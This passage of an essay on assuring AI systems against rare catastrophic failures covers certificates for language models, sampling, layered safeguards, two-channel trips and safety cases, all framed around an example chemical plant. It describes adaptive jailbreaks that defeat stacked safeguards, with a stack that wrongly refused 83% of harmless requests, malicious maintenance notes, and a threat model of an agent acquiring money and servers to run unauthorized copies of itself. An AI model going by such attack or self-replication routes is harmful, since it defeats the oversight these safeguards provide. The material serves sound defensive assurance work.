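In the image experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, only 56% of the images were both certified and correctly classified, compared with the 70% that ordinary smoothing certified. The radius was also small, at 0.14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over an image's 150,528 values changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness step.

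### Certificates for language models

Words, unlike temperatures, cannot be varied by small numerical amounts, so an assessor of a language model must first decide which texts belong in S.

One approach uses embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bounds the effect of small changes to these numbers in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. For changes within a radius of 0.002, it certified that the most likely next token would stay the same for 54% of 50 texts. Some certificates obtained with that setting were false. Widening the safety margin removed the known errors but reduced the share to 40%. No errors remained among 150 texts across two models, but the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to 2%. Each certificate also covers hardly any alternative texts, because replacing a word usually changes its embedding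 by far more than 0.002.

The sentence filters in the competition had a more meaningful S. For each sentence, S was the smallest box containing the embeddings of a set of generated rewordings. A proof covers those rewordings and everything else in the box, but it applies only to a small classifier with 4,000 parameters, not to the language model that produced the embeddings. A counterexample may also be a point in the box that matches no real sentence.

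Long texts can make the bounds looser. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) tested recurrent models, which update an internal state after each token, with the altered token up to 1,024 tokens away from the document. The size of the change that could be certified with intervals fell sharply with distance in two models with gated updates, but not in two whose updates were simpler and had no negative coefficients. Developers who want proofs may therefore have to choose an architecture that keeps the bounds tight over long texts.

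If the set is defined by how many tokens an attacker may insert, it contains real texts. Suppose a filter recognises a dangerous instruction in a maintenance note, and an attacker adds up to k tokens to disguise it. Zargarbashi and colleagues point out that the defender's check must reverse the attacker's operation, so the defender has to delete tokens. The defender can run the filter on every version of the note with up to k tokens removed and reject the note if any version is flagged. The disguise must fail because one of these versions is the original note, which the filter flags.

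The number of times the defender must run the filter depends on where the attacker can insert tokens. If the attacker can add up to 20 tokens, but only at the end, the defender needs 21 runs. If the attacker can insert up to three anywhere, and the resulting note has 200 tokens, the defender needs 1,333,501. Each additional version the filter checks is also another chance of a false alarm. The guarantee does not cover an instruction that the filter would have missed even without the inserted tokens, or an attacker who rewrites the note.

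SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, needs fewer runs but relies on a stronger assumption. It changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a guarantee against adversarial suffixes, strings that an attacker appends to a request. The guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the suffix have changed. In the paper's example, the average prompt has 168 characters, of which 95 are the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes to the suffix were always enough to break the attack, it would fail on each copy about 99% of the time.

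*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces the assumption that an altered attack always fails with a weaker one, that it succeeds with at most a small probability ε. Under either assumption, the guarantee does not apply to a suffix that still works after random changes, and an attacker can search for one.

Generated text is harder to certify because a certificate for one token normally assumes that all earlier tokens are unchanged, but an attacker who alters an early token also affects every later one. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) points out that this makes classifier certificates unsound for whole answers. They are also too strict, because they treat any change of wording as a failure. The paper instead certifies that an attacker cannot induce a particular harmful output by tampering with the training data, but it does not cover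 tampering with prompts. A plant agent that picks one option from a short menu would avoid much of this difficulty, since its action could be a single token.

### Combining proof with sampling

A proof that covers most inputs is still useful, because an assessor can sample the rest. Suppose a verifier proves that failures can occur only in a region R, which has probability w under the operational distribution. The failure rate is then

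r = w × p_R,

where p_R is the failure rate inside R. After n clean runs inside R, p_R is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence. To certify a rate τ, the assessor therefore needs

n = 3w/τ.

In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar work this out for a target of one in a billion.

| Probability of the unproved region | Clean runs needed to certify 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|
| 1 (no proof) | 3 billion |
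| 10⁻³ | 3 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ or less | none |

This does not contradict the earlier lower bound on labels, because the proof excludes the bad system on which that bound depends.

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, divides a program's inputs according to the branches the program takes. In their example, a solver proves in one call that a monitor always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the total. The solver cannot analyse the condition that applies to larger inputs, so DiSE samples only those, and each run is about 176 times more informative than a run on a random input. At every step, DiSE chooses between more proof and more sampling, depending on which should reduce the remaining uncertainty more for the computation it takes.

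The table's figures are calculated, and the experiments involved much higher rates. For a condition that held on about 0.7% of inputs, DiSE needed about 520 runs to decide whether the rate was above or below a threshold. Ordinary sampling could not decide within 200,000 runs when the threshold was close to the rate. DiSE found the exact rate for 59 of 126 benchmark programs, but ordinary sampling gave a narrower interval on 62. Proof helps most when a program has large regions with simple behaviour.

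The method works because these programs are deterministic, their inputs are bounded integers, and the assumed input distribution treats each input variable as independent. DiSE can therefore calculate the probability of a region exactly and sample directly from it. Of the 601 programs in the original collection, 158 used features the tool does not support and 147 ran past the time limit.

For a neural network, an assessor would need

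- a definition of failure that a computer can check,
- a verifier that can prove large regions safe, rather than tiny balls around individual inputs,
- a model of the operational distribution accurate enough to bound the probability of the unproved region, and
- a way to draw inputs from that region.

A controller with few inputs might meet these conditions. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, and dividing each into ten ranges gives 100,000 boxes for a verifier to check. Twenty sensors divided the same way would give 10²⁰ boxes, although a good verifier might prove many of them safe at once. For an agent that reads free text, no current verifier can prove the absence of failures across a region that covers most of the operational distribution.

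Meeting the last condition can also take years. If the plant's assessor has to wait for suitable inputs to appear in the logs, collecting three million from a region with probability 10⁻³ takes three billion commands, or more than eight years of the fleet's operation. The assessor would have to label only those three million, but a simulator that can generate such inputs directly would avoid the wait. If the region is twice as probable as the model implies, the certified failure rate also doubles.

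Attackers can still choose inputs from the unproved region, where the assessor has only a statistical certificate.

### Whether harm can be specified

A verifier needs an exact property to check, but nobody has a formal definition of "catastrophic". Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, regard missing specifications as a basic obstacle. Engineers use machine learning for tasks that they cannot program explicitly, so the training data has to stand in for a specification. Many of the competition's image problems use a substitute property, which requires the network's answer to stay the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given image, but a network can satisfy this property and still give the wrong answer.

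This objection defeats any attempt to prove that a language model will never cause harm, but it is weaker against proofs that a model obeys simple limits on its actions. The power-grid problems in VNN-COMP, for example, concern whether a network's proposed settings keep generator output, voltages and line flows within tolerance. An engineer at the example plant could specify that no command may set the pressure above 8 bar or raise the pressure while reducing the cooling flow. Breaking either rule could cause a particular catastrophe, although the rules do not cover every possible one.

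Limits on single commands can miss the dangers Rosenthal noted, which develop over several cycles. A more ambitious property requires the system to stay within safe limits after every step, from every permitted state. Ladner and colleagues included 12 problems of this type, based on control tasks with two to six state variables. α,β-CROWN proved the property for six and found counterexamples for the other six.

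Such a proof applies to a mathematical model of the controlled system. In a related group of problems about a quadrotor drone, the model was a small neural network trained to approximate the drone's motion. α,β-CROWN settled all 80 problems, but a proof about that network might not hold for the drone if the approximation is poor.

When a language model writes the commands, checking each command is much easier than proving something about the model. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) takes this approach. It verifies the deterministic computations around a language model but not the model itself. A short verified program that rejects any setpoint above 8 bar can enforce that limit for every possible maintenance note, including those an attacker writes.

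### Attackers who leave the set

Real attackers have no reason to stay within S. For example, a proof about brightness changes of 1/255 does not rule out failures caused by a sticker on a road sign.

Engineers can sometimes answer this by making S cover everything a channel can carry. In the two-neuron example, the proof covers readings from 0 to 3. If code rejects all other readings before they reach the network, an attacker who controls the sensor cannot send the network a reading outside S through that channel. This works for a few numerical inputs with known ranges, but it is much harder for free text, where S would have to contain every note anyone could write.

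A larger S also makes useful properties harder to satisfy. A rule such as "never raise the pressure" may be right near the column's limit but wrong during start-up, so the engineer has to state exactly when it applies. Even then, the proof relates commands to reported readings, not to the actual condition of the plant. An attacker could make a sensor report 80 degrees when the column is at 120. That reading lies within S, but a command that satisfies every proved property at 80 degrees may be dangerous at 120.

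## Arguing from system structure

A structural argument for safety relies on how a system is built and what it can do, in addition to test results. One example is a safety case that relies on a spring-loaded relief valve. The valve opens when the pressure in the column is high enough, so a false temperature reading does not affect it, although the same reading can defeat a proof about an agent's commands. Structural arguments can support failure rates far lower than an assessor could establish by labelling outputs, but each needs a premise about the system that the labels do not check.

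### Limiting the consequences

The most direct structural argument is that the system cannot cause the catastrophe, whatever the model outputs. Engineers at the example plant could use several kinds of limit to prevent it.

| Limit | Example in the plant | What it prevents | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent's account can write two setpoints and nothing else | Direct control of valves and alarms | Harm through those two setpoints |
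| Physical interlock | A relief valve, and a hard-wired trip with its own pressure gauge | Overpressure, if they work | Needless shutdowns, and harm unrelated to pressure |
| Rate limit | Each command can change the pressure by at most 0.1 bar | Sudden jumps | Slow drift over many commands |
| Reversible actions | Product waits in a holding tank until a laboratory has tested it | Delivery of a contaminated batch | Immediate damage, such as a fire |

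These limits work against attackers and backdoors as well as accidents, because they do not depend on why the agent issued a command. They can also reduce the testing needed. If they exclude every catastrophe, the acceptance gate's certificate has to cover only ordinary mistakes, and 299 clean labels are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1%.

The argument assumes that the agent has no other route to the same harm and that each limit works when needed. An agent that cannot disable the pressure trip might still write a shift report that persuades an operator to bypass it. Under the rate limit in the table, raising the pressure from 5 bar to 8 bar takes 30 commands, or two and a half hours. That is plenty of time for an operator to intervene, but only if someone is watching. Otherwise the limit just delays the accident, since a frozen sensor can produce the same wrong command 30 times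 in a row.

Engineers can also limit only the harms they have thought of. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) points out that complex systems often fail while every component is working correctly, because the components interact in ways nobody anticipated. Such failures often happen because the engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly. For example, a relief valve that vents toxic gas protects the column but not the people downwind.

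### Multiplying layers of protection

If no single limit rules out a catastrophe, engineers can add safeguards and multiply their miss rates to estimate how often all of them would fail together. Suppose two filters each miss one dangerous command in 1,000. If their misses are independent, only one dangerous command in a million gets past both.

But if one dangerous command in 10,000 defeats both filters for the same reason, the joint miss rate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times higher. Each filter's own miss rate is still one in 1,000, so testing the filters separately would not reveal the difference. For miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint rate is

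p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. In this example ρ is only 0.1. To keep the joint rate below two in a million, it would have to be below 0.001.

An assessor could check how dependent the two filters' failures are by measuring how often both miss the same command, but that requires millions of labelled dangerous commands. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that measuring dependence directly leads back to the original problem of testing for very rare failures. They found experience from earlier projects little better, because a few past successes in making programs fail differently do not make the next success almost certain.

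### Experiments on separately written programs

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system follows the majority answer. The best-known test, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), compared 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program decided whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the researchers ran all of them on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have happened on about 127, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

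Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 programs passed an entry test of 200 cases. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs failed independently.

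Much of the overlap came from one geometric mistake. Two parts of the specification require the program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, and it occurred in all three languages.

Majority voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. About 68% of groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and none failed on more than 419 inputs. Voting corrected mistakes that only one program in a group made, including those of a program that failed on 10,469 inputs, but it could not correct a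 mistake that two members shared.

This is a useful gain in ordinary reliability, but it doesn't justify multiplying failure rates. Two programs that each fail on 419 inputs in a million should fail together on fewer than one in a million if their failures are independent, but on all 419 if the same mistake causes them.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much of the expected benefit remains. They used twelve models to write solutions to 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced. When all the programs came from the same model, voting produced less than 30% of that gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the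 prompt.

None of these experiments measured failure rates nearly as low as those that matter for catastrophes. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such low rates, and that informal arguments for independence are too weak to replace one.

### Why hard inputs create dependence

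Ambiguous specifications and shared training explain some of the common mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini add that some inputs are harder than others, which leads developers to make the same mistakes even when they have nothing in common.

Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written program fails on input x. Two independently written programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

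P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard.

For example, suppose two in every 1,000 dangerous commands are hard to recognise. Each filter misses half of these hard commands, independently of the other filter, and catches all the other dangerous commands. Each filter then misses one dangerous command in 1,000, but both filters miss the same command one time in 2,000. That is 500 times the product of their miss rates, although neither filter influences the other.

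If the filters work in different ways, the variance becomes the covariance between their two difficulty functions. This can be small or even negative if the inputs that are hard for one filter are easy for the other, which is why engineers try to combine dissimilar safeguards. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus flight control systems had by then accumulated massive operating experience, apparently with no critical failures where they used diverse software. Diversity can work, but it is hard to predict how much a particular pair of programs will gain from it.

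### Layered safeguards under attack

Attackers make the dependence worse because they look for inputs that every layer misses. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) studied this with seven safeguards for Vicuna-7B, a small, older open model. The safeguards included a guard model that classifies prompts and responses, two classifiers that read Vicuna's internal state, and a method that compares the model's responses to several altered copies of a prompt. An adaptive attack tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, searching separately against each safeguard.

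If two safeguards had different weaknesses, different requests should have succeeded against each. But some requests are easier to get answered than others, so the requests that succeed against two identical safeguards would overlap more than by chance, though not completely. As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed compared separate runs of the attack on the unprotected model and found a correlation of 0.620 between the sets of successful requests.

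None of the 21 pairs of safeguards was distinguishable from this baseline. Five pairs were above it, by at most 0.026, but the uncertainty interval for a typical pair was 0.343 wide. Differences in difficulty between requests explained 71% of the association among pairs that did not include the guard model. The results therefore do not show that similarities between particular safeguards caused the shared failures, but they also do not justify multiplying the safeguards' miss rates.

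In these separate searches, a different prompt could defeat each safeguard. A real attacker needs a single prompt that passes every layer, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked the complete stack. Wherever the data were precise enough to compare, the attack succeeded more often than predicted from the safeguards' individual results. The stack also wrongly refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%.

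The guard model provided most of the protection, reducing the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Comparing altered copies reduced it to 65%, and the other five safeguards made no measurable difference. One of the internal-state classifiers separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but blocked none of the prompts the attack had optimised against it. A second attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

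The exact rates may not apply to newer models, but a designer who had seen only the first attack would have overestimated the guard model's strength against the second by a factor of about six.

### A second channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that failures are independent. They consider a safety system with two channels, A and B, either of which can shut a plant down. Channel A is complex and will occasionally fail, while channel B is so simple that it may have no faults.

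The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the UK. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it was perfect, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands (events that require a shutdown). The backup was hard-wired and much simpler.

Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning it would fail on at least one possible demand. The argument has four steps.

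1. The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so a system failure requires that A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does.
3. B's imperfection is a fixed property of its design and does not vary between demands. If p_A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on a random demand.
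4. The probability that A fails and B is imperfect is therefore p_A × p_B, and the system's failure probability is no higher.

Multiplying the two channels' failure rates is invalid because a hard demand makes both channels more likely to fail. However, the probability that channel B contains a fault can be multiplied by the other channel's failure rate, since the difficulty of a demand doesn't affect whether the fault exists.

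In practice, the assessor has to estimate both probabilities, and the estimates may be linked. If A fails a test because the engineers misunderstood the safety requirements, the assessor should also become less confident in B. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes that affect both channels, and assume that both fail whenever such a cause is present:

P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B,

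where P_A and P_B are the assessor's estimates. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for P_A and 10⁻² for P_B, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* repeats the calculation with 10⁻³ for P_B and obtains 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect does not even halve the total, because most of what remains is C. UK nuclear guidance recommends never claiming less than 10⁻⁵ for such common causes.

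The evidence for P_B comes from formal proof, inspection and failure-free testing. If any of these reveals a fault, the claim of perfection is void and the engineers must replace the channel. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the method to a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure rate is so low that it is practically perfect.

An incident in 2005 shows how a common cause can defeat a separate monitor. On an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London, two engines stopped because their fuel tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer controlling the fuel pumps issued correct commands but could not transmit them. Another device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check the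 safety of the whole system, for example whether each tank has enough fuel, and not just whether a component meets its specification. In the example plant, the trip should therefore read its own pressure gauge and act directly on the column.

If the agent issues one dangerous command in a million, or about one a day across the plant's fleet, and each creates a demand on a trip system that fails with probability 2 × 10⁻⁵, the expected time between catastrophes is 50,000 days, or 137 years. Extending that to a thousand years would require the agent's rate of dangerous commands to fall to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. The zero-failure test for that rate takes about 22 million clean labels, compared with 1.1 trillion to meet the same target without the trip system. This assumes that the agent's dangerous commands resemble the demands on which engineers tested channel A.

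If an attacker chooses demands on which A always fails, the limit rises to C + P_B, or about 1% with the first set of figures. That is much weaker than 2 × 10⁻⁵, but a more skilful attacker cannot raise it further by choosing inputs, because no input defeats a perfect B. The limit does not cover tampering with the gauge or the wiring.

Either channel can also shut the plant down when there is no danger. Littlewood and Rushby count these false trips as a drawback of adding the second channel. An attacker might cause them.

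### Splitting a catastrophe into necessary steps

Some catastrophes require several successes in a row. For example, an AI agent trying to run unauthorized copies of itself might have to obtain money, rent a server, install its software and start it. Complete successes are too rare to measure directly, so evaluators can prepare the starting point for each step, test the steps separately and multiply the success rates.

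*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the conclusion depends on what the agent loses when an attempt fails. Its example is a task with four steps, called milestones. The evaluators test each milestone ten times, and the agent fails every time. They want to certify, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within B attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone.

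Suppose first that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning.

1. If the success probabilities are p₁ to p₄, the chance of seeing 40 failures is the product of the four values (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰. The assessor considers every combination for which this chance is at least 2.5%.
2. Among these combinations, the product p₁p₂p₃p₄ is largest when each probability is 8.8%. It is then about 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.
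3. To complete the task, the agent needs four successes in a row. Such a run can end at any of B − 3 attempts, so the chance of completion is at most (B − 3) × 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.
4. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

A more exact, computer-assisted calculation raises the limit to 185. But if the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes in total, and the same 40 test results cover just 10 attempts.

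Splitting the task makes the evidence much stronger. Forty failures at the complete task would show only that the agent's chance of completing it in a single run is at most 8.8%. With separate milestones and full resets, that limit is nearly 1,500 times lower.

The effect of resets grows with the number of attempts. To certify a completion risk of at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 clean results if every failure resets progress, and about 16 million if progress is kept. Engineers therefore have a good reason to end the agent's session, change its credentials and restore its settings after a failed attempt. However, a reset doesn't remove what an attacker may have learned from the failure.

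The certificate also requires that the agent is never more likely to succeed at a milestone in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests do not check this assumption. An agent that reaches the third milestone by itself may have learned something on the way that the evaluators' prepared starting point did not include. The researchers cite earlier work showing that estimates from milestones can be lower than the agent's actual success rate on the whole task.

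Limiting the average success rate is not enough either. Suppose a hidden condition is present in 1% of deployments, and every attempt succeeds when it is present and fails when it is absent. Across deployments, the agent then has a 1% success rate at each of two milestones. It completes both in one deployment out of 100, not the one out of 10,000 that multiplying the rates would give. In the plant, a frozen sensor could have this effect by misleading the agent, the success predictor and the operator together. Without a limit on how success at one milestone can depend on success at another, testing the milestones separately gives no stronger guarantee than testing the whole task.

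The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route. The test record came from a 2024 evaluation of two early Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, so the result illustrates the method but does not describe current agents.

### What classical assurance requires

To justify any of these premises, engineers have to understand the system. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that this is how aviation achieves failure rates that nobody could confirm by testing. Engineers identify the hazards, write precise requirements, and check that the design and the software meet them. This gives them good reason to believe, before the final tests, that the system has few or no faults.

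That prior confidence makes testing much more valuable. With it, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more, whereas testing alone supports only an even chance of another n. A manufacturer can then test for 10,000 hours, operate a small fleet for 100,000, and use that experience to justify the next period of operation.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this approach infeasible for AI at present. Developers train a learned component on a limited set of examples, and its internal workings are too opaque to provide the necessary understanding. Testing alone cannot make up for this lack of understanding. They therefore recommend trusting the learned component as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler guards, ending with conventional systems that engineers can fully analyse.

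They also recognise that many guards need AI themselves. A self-driving car's guard, for example, has to identify other vehicles. The example plant is an easier case because an ordinary gauge can measure pressure. No such instrument can detect whether a maintenance note is honest or whether a chatbot's answer will help someone build a weapon. A guard for those dangers has to interpret language, so it may make the same mistakes as the model it is guarding.

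## Combining the evidence to decide what the gate may do

The owner of the example plant has to decide which commands may take effect without a person's approval. No single method settles this for every command.

### A decision procedure for the plant

Engineers first list the worst failure that each type of command could cause. A slightly wrong purity target is an ordinary failure because it spoils some product until the next command corrects it. Rupturing the column or releasing toxic gas is a catastrophic failure. If the engineers can't tell which kind a failure is, they should treat it as catastrophic.

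Random sampling is enough to certify the gate against ordinary failures. Suppose the owner can tolerate a wrong purity target in 1% of accepted commands, or about three a day on one column. While a person still approves every command, the assessor labels a random sample of 2,550 commands that the gate would have accepted, and certifies the gate at 95% confidence if at most 17 are wrong. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass about 90% of the time. The labeling takes about 43 hours at one minute per command.

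The engineers then remove as many catastrophic actions as they can. They let the agent write only the purity and pressure setpoints, and add a short verified program that rejects any pressure above 8 bar. A hard-wired trip shuts the column down if the pressure becomes dangerous anyway. A separate copy of the agent sets the pressure and never receives the maintenance notes, so a malicious note can affect only the purity.

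Some risk remains. For example, a pressure below 8 bar might be dangerous during start-up, and the trip might fail. For each claim that the plant's safety still depends on, the assessor writes down the evidence, the assumption that connects the evidence to the plant, and an observation that would refute the claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No command sets the pressure above 8 bar | Proof of the checking program | The agent has no other way to change the pressure | A setpoint change that bypassed the program |
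| The trip fails on at most 2 in 100,000 dangerous commands | Tests of its complex channel, proof and inspection of its simple one | The agent's dangerous commands resemble the tested demands, and common causes of failure are as rare as assumed | A fault in the simple channel |
| At most 1.4 in 10 million accepted commands are dangerous | 22 million clean commands in a simulator | The simulator recognises every danger, and future inputs resemble the sample | A dangerous command that the simulator passed |
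| Maintenance notes cannot affect the pressure | The design, and tests that change only the notes | Notes have no indirect route to the second copy | A pressure command that changes with a note |

The permitted failure rates in the second and third rows multiply to about 2.7 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to the fleet's target of one catastrophe in a thousand years. Labelling 22 million commands by hand would take one engineer more than 180 years, so the third claim depends on an automatic simulator.

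Other methods can add evidence if their assumptions hold. Importance sampling requires a proposal distribution that covers every important kind of failure, and near-miss forecasts require a straight tail. Red-teaming requires that attackers be no more capable than the testers, and worst-case proofs require that inputs stay inside the proven set.

If all the claims hold, the gate may accept both kinds of command. If the claim about dangerous pressures fails, the gate may still accept purity commands, but every pressure command goes to a person.

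### When doubt about the argument exceeds the failure rate

A 95% certificate for a failure rate of one in a million leaves a 5% error allowance, which is 50,000 times the rate itself. If the sample is valid, this gap is less of a concern because systems much worse than the target almost never pass. In the zero-failure test with 3.0 million labels, a system with twice the target rate passes once in 400 attempts, and one with ten times the target rate passes about once in 10 trillion.

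Doubts about the test's assumptions do not shrink in this way. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the simulator misses some dangerous condition, and that the agent's true failure rate would then be one in 1,000. The probability that the next command is dangerous is about

0.95 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ = 5.1 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 51 times the certified rate. More labels would barely reduce it, because the same simulator would pass the same bad commands. To bring the second term down to 10⁻⁶, the assessor would have to be 99.9% sure of the simulator. If the assessor has no idea how bad the failure rate would be in that case, the worst-case formula of Bishop and colleagues gives about 5%.

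Assessors cannot multiply the error rates of several methods that share a weakness. If a random sample, a red team and a near-miss forecast each have a 5% chance of misleading the assessor, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three mislead is one in 8,000. But if all three rely on the same simulator, and there is a 3% chance that it misses a dangerous condition, the chance that all three mislead could be 3%.

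The methods also measure different quantities. The failure rate on ordinary inputs might be one in a million, and the chance that a red team would miss a flaw might be 10%. Their product, one in 10 million, is not the probability of any event. The two rates in the table can be multiplied because the trip's failure rate applies specifically to dangerous commands.

When an argument depends on all of its claims being true, the doubts about each claim add up. If the assessor is 99% sure of each of the four claims in the table, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 96%.

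### Safety cases and risk thresholds

Safety engineers set out arguments of this kind in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and many other safety-critical industries have since adopted it. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the structure as a hierarchy. A main claim, such as "the gate may accept pressure commands", depends on smaller claims, which depend on still smaller ones or on evidence. An argument justifies each step, so a critic can challenge a specific part of the case, such as the claim that the simulator recognises every danger.

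Researchers have proposed safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues object that these safety cases mostly concern the moment of deployment and present a model as safe because its developer could not find problems. An aircraft maker also relies on decisions made throughout the design. One template offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

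Safety cases can also become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in approving a decision already made. Greenblatt argues that using them for frontier AI harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case includes collecting evidence about risks, from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

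AI developers' safety frameworks usually do not state how improbable a catastrophe must be. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they most often express acceptable risk through capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger particular safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in these terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another developer's framework, which starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the sequences of events that could cause them. That framework's thresholds depend on how far a model would uniquely enable one of those sequences.

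A capability threshold can specify when a developer should add safeguards, but not how often those safeguards may fail. A similar rule for the plant might require a relief valve on every column above a certain size without setting a standard for the valve's reliability.

Many developers also judge marginal risk, the difference between a model's risk and some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. For example, if a rule allows each release to be 10% riskier than the one before, ten releases can raise the risk to about 2.6 times its original level.

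The few explicit numbers are tentative. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak, modest and strong assurance with failure rates of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, and suggest "exceptional" assurance of around 10⁻¹² for existential risks. They call these allocations speculative. The plant fleet's thousand-year target is close to the strictest of these failure rates.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes far higher probabilities from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In this scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% probability of catastrophe. Outside assessors then estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the probability to about 40%. Both figures are judgments for a worked example, not proposed limits.

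### What driverless cars show about deployment

The long public record of driverless cars shows which claims a record of use can support. In 2013, US road traffic caused 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe.

| | Reported injuries | Deaths |
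|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 77 | 1.09 |
| Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher, at 95% confidence | 3.9 million | 275 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% lower, with an 80% chance of success | 161 million | 11 billion |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. In a mailing-list debate reproduced in Chambers's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), Derek Jones asked why anyone would assume such a small fleet when manufacturers sell over a million cars a year. Lorenzo Strigini replied that the calculation is about whether to allow mass operation. Customers' cars can supply the miles only after someone has approved it based on other evidence.

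Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company compared their crashes on surface streets with those of human drivers in the same areas, and counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries, or 841 fewer than average human drivers would have had over the same distance. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% lower, at about three instead of the expected 58 or so. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate.

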